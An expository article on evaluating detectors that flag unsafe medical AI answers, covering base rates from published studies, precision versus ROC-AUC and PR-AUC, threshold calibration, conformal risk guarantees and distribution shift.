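It is therefore better to report precision at several base rates than at one. Abbasi and colleagues report results at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. For Flag B, a developer could write "80% recall and a 16.6% false-positive rate, measured on 500 unsafe and 500 safe answers; precision 35% if 10% of answers are unsafe, 20% if 5% are, and 4.6% if 1% are". This is one line longer than "83% precision at 80% recall", but hospitals can look up the precision at the base rate closest to their own. The developer should also say where the safe answers came from.

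### How often is medical AI output unsafe?

To use such a line, a hospital needs a rough estimate of its own base rate. Published estimates range from zero to more than half, mostly because researchers counted different things and asked different questions.

The study by Draelos and colleagues is the closest to everyday use of a chatbot, and it found rates of unsafe answers from 5.0% to 13.5%. The questions were short, like those people type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby's high fever. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written an answer marked it unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it. One unsafe answer advised shaking a child's head to get playdough out of an ear.

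Those rates may be too low for the definition of "unsafe answer" used here, which includes harm through omission. The physicians separately labeled 18% to 22% of answers as missing critical information. They called 21.6% to 43.2% of answers "problematic", but that category is too broad because it also covers poor writing. On the other hand, Draelos and colleagues chose questions that ask for advice because they considered these the riskiest, so the rate over all health questions would presumably be lower. Only one physician rated each answer, and the chatbots date from late 2024.

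*First, do NOHARM* used harder questions. Its 100 basic cases come from written requests that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, with details changed to protect the patients, and the other 1,000 are variations on these. For each case, three physicians went through a long list of possible actions and rated the harm of taking a wrong one or omitting a right one. An error counted as severe only if all three had given it the most extreme rating. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 language models and four clinical search tools. An earlier version covered 31 models and reported severe harm in "up to 22%" of cases, a figure that still circulates, for example in *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026).

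These rates are for whole management plans, and a plan fails if it lacks one essential item. The program that compared the plans with the physicians' list often counted an action as missing when the model had only implied it. In the benchmark, always recommending no action risks severe harm in 37% of cases. Following a model with a rate of 24.6% is therefore still safer than doing nothing, at least for patients whose doctors already felt they needed help.

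*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool told the patient to wait for an appointment in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). The study tested the tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The tool had to choose between home care, an appointment within weeks, an appointment within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department.

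But the 64 responses come from only two medical situations, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, the tool made no such error in 128 responses. In cases where physicians considered two levels of urgency acceptable, it recommended less urgency than either in 3 of 480 responses. The tool's error rate was therefore 0%, 0.6% or 52%, depending on the cases. If 1% of a chatbot's users had one of the difficult emergencies and the tool failed half of them, those failures would add only about half a percentage point to the base rate, even though they would be among the worst answers in the stream.

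*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of more recent chatbots on 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. For each question, a panel listed in advance the mistakes that could plausibly harm a patient. Two lung specialists judged the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Major safety errors appeared in 3.3% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 6.0% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.0% from Grok 4.1.

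A third of those questions describe emergencies, a third are moderately urgent and a third are routine. Xiao and colleagues chose this split to compare the chatbots and say it doesn't represent what patients ask. The split affects the overall under-triage rates. Grok 4.1 under-triaged 22% of the emergencies and 13.3% of all questions, which means about 9% of the rest. If emergencies made up one question in twenty instead of one in three, and the other two groups stayed equal in size, Grok's overall rate would be just under 10%. The same change would lower ChatGPT-5.5's rate from 4.7% to about 3%.

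### Flag B at a low and a high estimate

An average of these results would have no clear meaning. A detailed plan for a difficult patient can go wrong in many more ways than a short reply about a cough, and "severe harm by unanimous vote" is a much narrower category than "could harm a patient". The chatbots in the oldest study are also two years older than those in the newest. It is unclear whether the studies as a group overstate how often answers are unsafe. They probably contain more difficult questions than a real stream would, but they present them more clearly than worried patients do, and Ramaswamy and colleagues think real users would fare no better than their written cases.

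The estimates give a range of values to use in the formula. In the table, Flag B is assumed to keep its 80% recall and 16.6% false-positive rate under each study's definition. This assumption is generous, since a detector trained to spot one kind of harm may do badly on another.

| Estimate | Lowest and highest rate | Flag B's precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *First, do NOHARM*: cases with a potentially severe error | 2.9% to 24.6% | 13% to 61% |
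| Xiao and colleagues: answers with a major safety error | 3.3% to 10.0% | 14% to 35% |
| Draelos and colleagues: unsafe answers | 5.0% to 13.5% | 20% to 43% |

For single answers to patients, 3.3% seems a fair low estimate of the unsafe share and 13.5% a fair high one. At the low estimate, 10,000 answers would produce 1,869 flags, and reviewers would find 264 unsafe answers among them, with about six false alarms for each. At the high estimate, they would find 1,080 unsafe answers among 2,516 flags, with about 1.3 false alarms for each. Precision would therefore be about 14% at the low estimate and 43% at the high one, both far below 83%.

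A hospital can narrow this range by having clinicians read a random sample of its own AI's answers, as a later section describes. Until then, it can't tell whether 14% or 43% of Flag B's warnings will be right. But it can plan for the false alarms, because Flag B will raise about 1,400 to 1,600 of them per 10,000 answers under either estimate.

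## What does ROC-AUC say about a flag, and what does it leave out?

ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks unsafe answers above safe ones across all thresholds. Unlike precision at a fixed recall, it doesn't depend on a particular threshold or base rate, which is why many papers use it as their main score. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but a hospital can't work out from it how many answers its reviewers will have to read or how many unsafe ones will get past them.

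### From thresholds to a curve

ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from radar signal detection. The curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls.

The ROC curve for the earlier example of twelve answers, five unsafe and seven safe, can be drawn by hand. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector flags nothing. Each time the threshold drops past an answer, the curve moves up by a fifth if the answer is unsafe or right by a seventh if it is safe. The two highest scores belong to unsafe answers, so the curve first climbs to 40% recall. The safe answer at 0.84 then moves it one step right, and the warfarin reply at 0.77 moves it up to 60%. The curve continues this way to the top right corner, where the detector flags everything.

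ROC-AUC is the area under this curve. Each safe answer adds a strip 1/7 wide, and the strip's height is the share of unsafe answers that score higher than that safe answer. The seven heights are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is their average, 0.80. ROC-AUC is also the share of pairs of one unsafe and one safe answer in which the unsafe answer scores higher, which here is 28 of the 35 pairs. A detector that scores at random gets about 0.5, and one that scores every unsafe answer above every safe one gets 1.

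### Why the base rate drops out

Suppose the stream contains ten copies of each safe answer. The base rate falls from 42% to 7%, and precision at a threshold of 0.60 falls from 67% to 17%. The curve has ten times as many steps to the right, each a tenth as wide, so its shape and area stay the same.

In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) used simulations to test whether ROC-AUC changes with the base rate. They ran three classifiers of different quality on sets of 10,000 cases in which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive, repeating every combination 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical ROC-AUC was the same at all three base rates, and the same classifier scored best at each.

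This lets a developer compare a detector tested on a half-unsafe set with one tested on a realistic stream, which precision doesn't allow. But the comparison is fair only if the two sets contain similar kinds of answers. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, advise against directly comparing models whose results come from different populations. Flag B's detector, for example, flagged 10% of plain safe answers and 43% of borderline ones in the previous section. Under the normal-curve model described below, those rates correspond to a ROC-AUC of about 0.93 against plain answers and 0.76 against borderline ones. Its overall ROC-AUC is 0.90 on a test set where a fifth of the safe answers are borderline, and 0.85 at the cancer clinic, where half are.

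ROC-AUC also doesn't reflect where the threshold is set. If a developer divided every risk score by 100, the ranking and the ROC-AUC wouldn't change, but a system with its threshold at 0.75 would stop flagging anything. Precision, review load and residual risk all depend on the threshold and the base rate, which ROC-AUC doesn't take into account. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no ROC-AUC value is high enough to label a model useful.

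### What an area of 0.90 means for Flag B

Calculating a false-positive rate from ROC-AUC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. The most common one, according to *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, is that the scores for safe and unsafe answers follow normal curves (bell curves) with the same spread. The curve for unsafe answers lies to the right of the curve for safe answers by a distance d, measured in standard deviations. This distance determines both the ROC-AUC and the false-positive rate at any given recall.

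If one unsafe and one safe answer are drawn at random, the difference between their scores averages d and has a standard deviation of √2. The chance that the unsafe answer scores higher is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Running this backwards gives the distance, and the distance gives the false-positive rate at any recall:

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(ROC-AUC)

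false-positive rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(recall) − d)

For a ROC-AUC of 0.90, Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, so d is 1.81. At 80% recall, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, and subtracting 1.81 leaves −0.97. Flag B's false-positive rate is the area under the standard normal curve below that point, about 16.6%. The table shows the results of the same calculation at higher recall targets for the stream of 10,000 answers, 500 of them unsafe.

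| Recall | False-positive rate | Answers flagged | Precision | Residual risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 16.6% | 1,980 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 30% | 3,280 | 14% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 43% | 4,590 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 70% | 7,110 | 7% | 0.2% |

Every row has a ROC-AUC of 0.90. Moving from 95% to 99% recall would catch 20 more unsafe answers, but reviewers would have to read about 2,520 more answers, or 126 for each additional unsafe answer caught.

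Flag A has a false-positive rate of 0.86% at 80% recall, which requires a d of 3.22 and a ROC-AUC of about 0.989. Raising ROC-AUC from 0.90 to 0.989 cuts false alarms at that recall by a factor of 19, although the increase looks modest on the usual scale. Even Flag A's detector would have to flag about 18% of safe answers to reach 99% recall.

Real scores rarely follow the assumption exactly. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* warns that the normal-curve model is theoretical and doesn't occur in real life, especially in small samples. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women and found a ROC-AUC of 0.91. At the commonly recommended threshold, ADNEX caught 414 of 434 malignant tumours (95% recall) and wrongly marked 164 of 460 benign ones (36%). From that ROC-AUC and recall, the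 equal-spread formula predicts that 42% of benign tumours would be marked. This estimate is close enough to show a hospital that a respectable ROC-AUC can come with many false alarms at high recall, but a developer who has the test data should measure the false-positive rate directly.

### Two detectors with the same area

The equal-spread assumption also hides the possibility that two detectors have the same area and behave very differently. *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* gives the version of the model that allows unequal spreads:

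recall = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate)), with ROC-AUC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

Here b is the spread of the safe scores divided by the spread of the unsafe scores, and a is the distance between their averages divided by the spread of the unsafe scores.

Suppose a "wide" detector spreads its unsafe scores twice as widely as its safe ones, so b is 0.5. It might be very good at spotting false statements but poor at spotting omissions, so some unsafe answers would rank at the top and others would be mixed in with the safe ones. A "narrow" detector spreads its unsafe scores half as widely as its safe ones, so b is 2. Nearly all its unsafe answers get fairly high scores, but so do some safe ones. Both detectors have a ROC-AUC of 0.90 if a is 1.43 for the wide one and 2.87 for the narrow one.

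| Recall | False-positive rate, wide detector | False-positive rate, narrow detector | Precision at a 5% base rate, wide | Precision at a 5% base rate, narrow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.2% | 7.6% | 93% | 26% |
| 80% | 12% | 16% | 26% | 21% |
| 95% | 66% | 27% | 7% | 16% |
| 99% | 96% | 39% | 5% | 12% |

The curves cross at about 83% recall. A developer comparing the two detectors at 80% recall would pick the wide one, but if a hospital later raised its target to 95%, that detector would flag two-thirds of the safe answers.

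Something similar happens with real medical tests. *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), a paper on software for analysing ROC curves, compares a standard neurological scale with a blood marker as predictors of a poor outcome in 141 patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst aneurysm. At false-positive rates from 0% to 10%, the areas under the two curves were 3.1% and 3.0% of the whole plot, a difference well within chance. Between 90% and 100% recall, they were 4.3% and 1.4%, a statistically significant difference. Robin and colleagues wanted a test with few false positives, so the gap at high recall didn't matter to them, but it would probably be the deciding factor in choosing a safety flag.

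They compared partial areas, each covering one band of the curve. In either band, a perfect test would score 10% and a useless one 0.5%. Richardson and colleagues also used a partial area, limited to false-positive rates up to 10%, to distinguish two simulated classifiers whose curves crossed and which couldn't be separated by full area. That band suits a team that can review only a few answers, but a high-recall flag should be measured in the band at the top of the curve, where recall is high.

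A partial area still averages over several operating points. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* cautions that the result can depend heavily on the chosen band and that the comparison may lack statistical power. If the operator has already fixed the recall, comparing the false-positive rates at that recall is simpler.

### The argument over precision-recall curves

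The main alternative to the ROC curve plots precision against recall. The area under it, often called PR-AUC or AUPRC, is commonly calculated by averaging the precision at each unsafe answer's score. In the example of the dozen answers, these precisions are 100%, 100%, 75%, 67% and 56%, so the area is 0.79. With ten copies of each safe answer, the area drops to 0.50, although the detector ranks the answers as before.

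The chance level also changes with the base rate. A detector that scores at random has a precision equal to the base rate at every recall, so its expected area is about 0.42 in the original example and 0.07 after the copying. An area of 0.50 could therefore be close to chance on one test set and far above it on another. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the chance level and dividing by it, but the result still varied with the base rate, by an amount that depended on the classifier.

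*The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for precision-recall curves when positives are rare. Flag B's precision, for example, falls from 83% on the test set to 20% on the stream, while its place on the ROC plot stays the same. A reader who takes a low false-positive rate to mean few false alarms will misjudge such a flag, whereas the precision-recall plot shows the false alarms directly.

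Richardson and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the base rate can work out the precision from any point on the ROC curve, so the curve hides nothing. But Saito and Rehmsmeier are right about how people misread the plot, and a hospital deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know the precision. The disagreement is sharper over which curve's area to use when choosing between detectors.

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the widespread belief that PR-AUC is better whenever positives are rare. They prove that ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can both be written as 1 minus an average of false-positive rates, taken at the scores of the positive cases. PR-AUC first divides each rate by the share of all cases that score higher than that positive case, so it gives extra weight to false alarms near the top of the ranking.

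Swapping two adjacent answers that the detector has put in the wrong order raises ROC-AUC by the same amount wherever the pair is, but it raises PR-AUC more when the pair has high scores. In the twelve-answer example, the safe answer at 0.84 is just above the unsafe one at 0.77, and the safe answer at 0.41 is just above the unsafe one at 0.33. Swapping either pair raises ROC-AUC from 0.80 to 0.83, but PR-AUC rises by 0.05 for the first swap and 0.014 for the second.

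Only the second swap helps a flag that has to catch everything, because it lets the operator reach 100% recall with eight flags instead of nine. The first changes nothing at 80% recall or above, since the flag already catches both answers there. McDermott and colleagues therefore recommend ROC-AUC when the main concern is misses, as in cancer screening, and PR-AUC when it is false alarms, as when a laboratory can test only a few candidate drugs. ROC-AUC is better than PR-AUC for a safety flag, but it isn't ideal, because it doesn't favour the low-scoring mistakes either.

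They also found that PR-AUC can favour groups with more positive cases. In simulations with two groups, where 5% and 1% of cases were positive, selecting models by PR-AUC mostly improved the ranking in the 5% group, and in the more realistic set-up it worsened the ranking in the 1% group. On four real datasets the effect was weaker and mixed, though it grew with the difference between the groups. For a medical flag, selecting by PR-AUC could improve detection on a topic such as drug doses but worsen it on a topic where unsafe answers are rarer.

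Papers often state the belief with little support. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that stated it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still calls PR-AUC the more informative measure for highly imbalanced data, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects ROC-AUC for the narrower reason that its method is meant to limit the share of detections that are false. That is a reasonable objection when false alarms are the main concern.

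Guidance on medical prediction models favors ROC-AUC. Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures in *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025). They recommend reporting ROC-AUC, a plot comparing predicted with observed risk, a plot of the risk scores in each group, and a measure of clinical utility that weighs misses against false alarms. They advise against PR-AUC because it ignores true negatives, which for a flag are the safe answers that reach patients without delay. They accept precision and recall only as additions to the recommended set.

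Their objection to partial areas also applies to fixing recall. They write that the implications of requiring at least 90% recall depend on the base rate and the false-positive rate, though the requirement sounds sensible. They call such a minimum unsupported by decision theory, since nobody has weighed the cases caught against the false alarms. Flag B's table shows why this matters. A 99% recall target would send 71% of all answers to reviewers with this flag, but might require little review with another detector. The guidance covers models that predict a patient's condition, not detectors for AI output, but the same reasoning applies.

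### When a good ranking still gives an unreliable flag

An operator may set the threshold to limit residual risk, for example so that no more than 5% of released answers are wrong. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested whether detectors can stay within such a limit. They used four small open models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 8B, and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the answer options removed). A language model judged each answer against a reference answer, so the labels record errors and not harm.

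Phillips and colleagues compared two main kinds of risk score and also combined them into one. The first is semantic entropy. The model answers the same question ten more times with some randomness, and a second program groups the answers by meaning. The entropy is zero if all ten answers mean the same thing, and it rises as their meanings diverge. The second score comes from a correctness probe, which reads the model's internal values just before it answers, much like the hallucination detector of Vankadaru and colleagues. The probe needs labelled examples but no repeated answers.

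The system withholds any answer with a risk score above the threshold. Its coverage is the share of answers it releases, and a risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among released answers against coverage. For a flag, coverage is 1 minus the review load, and the error rate corresponds to the residual risk, except that it counts wrong answers instead of unsafe ones.

Target calibration error measures how well the system keeps its promise. For each target from 5% to 30%, the operator uses one set of labelled answers to find the loosest threshold that meets the target, then applies it to a fresh set. The measure is the average gap between the actual error rate and the target. On TriviaQA, the results were as follows, with the gaps in percentage points:

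| Model | Semantic entropy: ROC-AUC | Gap | Probe: ROC-AUC | Gap | Combined: ROC-AUC | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 4.1 | 0.813 | 7.3 | 0.863 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 4.5 | 0.888 | 6.3 | 0.910 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 21.5 | 0.752 | 7.4 | 0.785 | 5.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 3.6 | 0.750 | 3.5 | 0.796 | 2.9 |

For Gemma, semantic entropy and the probe have the same ROC-AUC, but semantic entropy's gap is about three times as large. For Qwen, the score with the best ROC-AUC has the largest gap. These comparisons are noisy, since each test set has only about 150 answers and the uncertainty on Gemma's 21.5 is about ±15 points. The measure also counts an error rate below the target as a failure, although a lower error rate doesn't harm patients.

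The clearest explanation for the failures is a group of answers that Phillips and colleagues call "confidently wrong". On many TriviaQA questions, Qwen gave answers with the same meaning every time, so the entropy was zero whether the answers were right or wrong. No threshold can separate answers with identical scores. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and 400 answers have zero entropy, including 40 of the wrong ones. The strictest threshold that releases any answers releases all 400, and 10% of them are wrong, so the operator can meet a 5% target only by releasing nothing. If the detector correctly ranks four out of five pairs of right and wrong answers among the other 600, its ROC-AUC is still about 0.82.

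Ministral had this problem on BioASQ. Semantic entropy had the highest ROC-AUC of any score, 0.811, but couldn't reduce the error rate to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Adding the probe lowered the error rate that could be reached before nearly every answer was withheld, even though the combined ROC-AUC was slightly worse, at 0.791. The probe gave different scores to answers with the same entropy, and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

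Combining the scores helped in most tests but not reliably on the medical exam questions, where the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time. For Ministral, adding the probe to semantic entropy cut ROC-AUC from 0.772 to 0.628 and raised the gap from 20 points to 53. All the tests used short answers from small models, so larger models that write paragraphs of advice may fail differently.

Gemma's combined score had nearly the same ROC-AUC on the general knowledge questions (0.785) as on the medical ones (0.789). But the gap was 5.7 points on the general questions and 65.7 on the medical ones, apparently because no threshold met any of the targets on the medical questions and the system withheld every answer. Phillips and colleagues score that case as if the system had released every answer. Gemma got 44% of the general questions wrong and 83% of the medical ones, but ROC-AUC is designed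 not to depend on this base rate.

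## How is a threshold set at a fixed recall, and does the recall hold in use?

To set a threshold for a fixed recall, a developer runs the detector on answers that people have already labelled unsafe and finds the highest threshold at which it still catches the required share. The recall measured on this sample is an estimate that can be wrong because the sample is small, and the recall in use can change when the medical model, its users or the definition of "unsafe" changes.

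### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a developer wants 80% recall and has a calibration set of 50 unsafe answers that weren't used to train the detector. The developer sorts them by risk score and puts the threshold just below the 40th highest, so the detector flags 40 of the 50. A higher threshold would miss the target, and a lower one would add unnecessary false alarms. The developer needs safe answers only afterwards, to measure the false-positive rate.

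The developer then freezes the threshold and tests it on new unsafe answers. Recall on the calibration set is no evidence that the flag works, because the procedure forces it to be 80%. A detector that scored answers at random would also reach 80% there, and it would flag about 80% of the safe answers too.

Recall on new answers will on average be slightly lower than on the answers used to set the threshold. The 50 sorted scores leave 51 gaps, counting the space above the highest and below the lowest, and a new unsafe answer's score is equally likely to fall in any of them. 40 of the gaps lie above the threshold, so the expected recall is 40/51, or 78.4%.

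That loss is small, but reusing data in other ways can cause a larger one. If the detector has trained on the same unsafe answers, it will score them higher than it scores new ones. The hijacked-agent detector, for example, fell three points short of its 80% target on new cases. If a developer tries ten detectors on one calibration set and keeps the one with the fewest false alarms, the choice partly reflects luck, so the chosen detector's precision also needs to be tested on new data.

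### How many unsafe answers a test needs

If the fresh test also has 50 unsafe answers and the flag catches 40, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 67% to 89%, so the flag might miss anywhere from one in nine unsafe answers to one in three. If it catches 400 of 500, the interval narrows to between 76% and 83%.

A hospital may want evidence that recall meets a minimum, such as 95%. If true recall were 95%, the chance of catching all of n unsafe answers would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. A test with 59 unsafe answers and no misses therefore shows recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

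| Recall to show, with 95% confidence | Unsafe answers needed if none are missed | Needed if one is missed | Random answers to label at a 5% base rate, if none are missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 280 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 580 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 1,180 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 5,980 |

These are minimum sizes, and a good flag will often fail a test this small. A flag with a true recall of 97% has only a one-in-six chance of catching all 59 unsafe answers. The sizes also apply only if the unsafe answers are independent. Testing a flag on 59 rewordings of six dangerous answers gives little more information about its recall than testing it on the original six.

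### Building in a margin

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a margin for sampling error. They work with any detector, good or bad, and make no assumption about the shape of its scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a version that limits an average loss, which for a flag can be the share of unsafe answers missed. With n unsafe calibration answers and a limit α on that share, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

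(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next unsafe answer as a miss. With 50 unsafe answers and a 20% limit on misses, the rule allows nine, so the flag has to catch 41 instead of 40. This raises expected recall on new unsafe answers from 78.4% to 80.4%, just above the 80% target.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data as well as the new case. If many hospitals each drew their own 50 answers and followed the rule, their flags would miss at most 20% of unsafe answers on average, but any one hospital could draw an unlucky set and miss more. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation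 of 1.14 percentage points, so quite a few individual splits exceeded the limit.

A hospital that will use only one threshold may prefer a guarantee about that threshold. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) provides one by treating each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. The operator starts with a threshold so low that it flags everything, then raises it in steps. At each step, the operator calculates the probability of seeing that few misses or fewer if the true miss rate were 20%. When this probability exceeds 5%, the operator stops and keeps the previous threshold. With 50 unsafe answers, the probability is 4.8% for five or fewer misses and 10.3% for six or fewer, so the flag must catch at least 45.

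| Rule, with 50 unsafe answers and an 80% target | Must catch | Average recall on new answers | Chance that true recall is below 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain count | 40 | 78.4% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 41 | 80.4% | 44% |
| Learn then Test, 95% confidence | 45 | 88.2% | 5% |

The extra confidence means more work for reviewers. Under the normal-curve model from the previous section, moving Flag B's detector from 80% to 88% recall raises its false-positive rate from 16.6% to about 27%, which adds roughly 950 false alarms per 10,000 answers. A larger calibration set needs less margin, so it adds fewer false alarms. In *CARE*, which uses Learn then Test to find facts missing from AI summaries, 15 calibration documents were too few to certify any threshold, so the system showed reviewers the whole source text. With 25 documents it showed them 34 sentences per medical consultation,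 and with 75 documents about 17.

Conformal risk control in its original form can't guarantee a precision such as 83%, because it requires a loss that never rises as the flag marks more answers. The share of unsafe answers missed meets this condition, but precision can rise or fall, as it did in the twelve-answer example. Learn then Test doesn't require this condition, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends conformal risk control to measures such as the share of detections that are false. A guarantee on precision would still stop holding once the base rate changed.

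A detector can also meet a guaranteed limit on misses without being useful. *CARE* calibrated several detectors so that at most 15% of summaries would contain an unflagged hallucination. GPT-5-mini met this limit by flagging 8% to 24% of sentences, depending on the type of document. The much smaller Qwen3.5-4B met it on both datasets tested by flagging every sentence.

### What the limit covers

A guarantee may limit something other than recall. In *SCOUT*, Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) built a system that finds tissue in scanned pathology slides, so that later software doesn't skip a biopsy fragment or analyse blank glass. A detector gives each slide a risk score and flags those where the system has probably gone wrong. They grouped related slides, usually by patient, and counted a group as a silent failure if it contained a failed slide that the detector hadn't flagged. They then used Learn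 then Test on 128 groups to set thresholds that would limit silent failures to 10% or 5% of all groups, and tested those thresholds on 113 other groups.

| Limit on silent failures | Slides flagged | Failed groups flagged | Silent failures | Failure rate among unflagged groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 31.4% | 61.9% | 11 of 113 | 10.4% |
| 5% | 71.2% | 95.2% | 3 of 113 | 2.9% |

Both settings stayed within their limits, but the 10% setting caught only 13 of the 21 failed groups. The limit allows this because it is a share of all groups, and only 18.6% of groups failed. (The 13 flagged groups and 11 silent failures add up to more than 21 because a group can have one slide flagged and another failed slide missed.) The margin was also needed, because at the 10% setting silent failures made up 4.7% of the calibration groups but 9.7% of the test groups.

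As Tommasino and Rinaldi note, the limit doesn't apply to the last column, which corresponds to residual risk. At the 10% setting, the failure rate among unflagged groups was slightly above 10%.

A medical chatbot's flagging system could meet a limit on silent failures (unsafe answers it doesn't flag) without flagging anything, if the limit is a share of all answers. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a system that flags nothing still meets a 10% limit. The limit would have to be 1% to require 80% recall. A hospital that reads "risk controlled at 10%" should therefore ask what the 10% is a share of.

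### When new answers differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control assumes exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the new case in with the calibration cases, nothing would show which one was new. Learn then Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that all the cases are independent draws from the same source.

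A new version of the medical model can suddenly break this assumption. Suppose the new version writes more fluently, and its unsafe answers score half a standard deviation lower while its safe answers score the same. Under the normal-curve model, Flag B's recall at the frozen threshold would fall from 80% to 63%. Flags per 10,000 answers would fall from 1,977 to 1,894, and precision from 20% to 17%. Reviewers would probably not notice these small changes, although the number of unsafe answers getting through would rise from 100 to 183.

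*CARE* recalibrated its thresholds for each model that wrote the summaries, so it doesn't show how an old threshold would have performed. But to meet the same limit on consultation notes, it had to flag 14% of Llama-3.3-70B's sentences, 38% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62% of GPT-5's. A score that is safe to ignore for one model may therefore not be safe for another.

New users can lower a flag's overall recall even if it still catches the same share of each kind of unsafe answer. Suppose a flag catches 84% of unsafe answers in English and 40% of those in Swahili. If a tenth of the unsafe answers are in Swahili, overall recall is about 80%. If that share rises to half as the service expands, recall falls to 62%. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an offline assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar whose instructions to the model originally covered English and Swahili. The project withdrew the bilingual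 version because nobody had evaluated it in Swahili. It is reasonable to apply the same rule to a flag and not use it in a language in which it hasn't been evaluated.

The effect of a shift is hard to predict. *ConformalGuard* (2026) set thresholds for detectors of unwanted email so that they would stop at most 1% of legitimate messages. With a threshold calibrated on messages from the company Enron, a detector using BERT, an older language model, stopped 2.1% of legitimate messages in another collection, while one using Claude stopped 0.6%. *CARE* took thresholds for omissions calibrated on one of five document types and applied them to another. They stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 cases, largely because Learn then Test had left a wide margin. The thresholds for hallucinations had a smaller margin. After calibration on the shorter discharge summaries from one hospital, 17.5% of the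 longer ones contained a hallucination that the system hadn't flagged.

When the data shift, some detectors keep their guarantee only by becoming less useful. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested filters that remove doubtful claims from a model's answers. With mismatched calibration data, some filters still held false claims within the limit, but they also removed many more true ones.

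The method gives the operator no reliable warning when its assumption fails. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) makes this point after applying a calibrated classifier of network attacks to data from a different network. Monitoring the scores can reveal a large change, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the theory to data that aren't exchangeable. But *ConformalGuard* notes that monitoring can't restore a guarantee under an arbitrary shift. The practical course for a hospital is to recalibrate on fresh labels for each new model version, language or patient group.

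### Disputed labels

Recall also depends on who decides which answers are unsafe. Two clinicians labelled the same 15 consultation summaries for *CARE*. With identical thresholds, the system missed 6.7% of the omissions one clinician had labelled and 21.0% of those the other had labelled, so it met the 15% limit only by the first clinician's labels. Fifteen summaries are too few to establish the true rate, but given this difference, a developer should state whose labels a recall figure uses and, if there were several labellers, give the recall for each.

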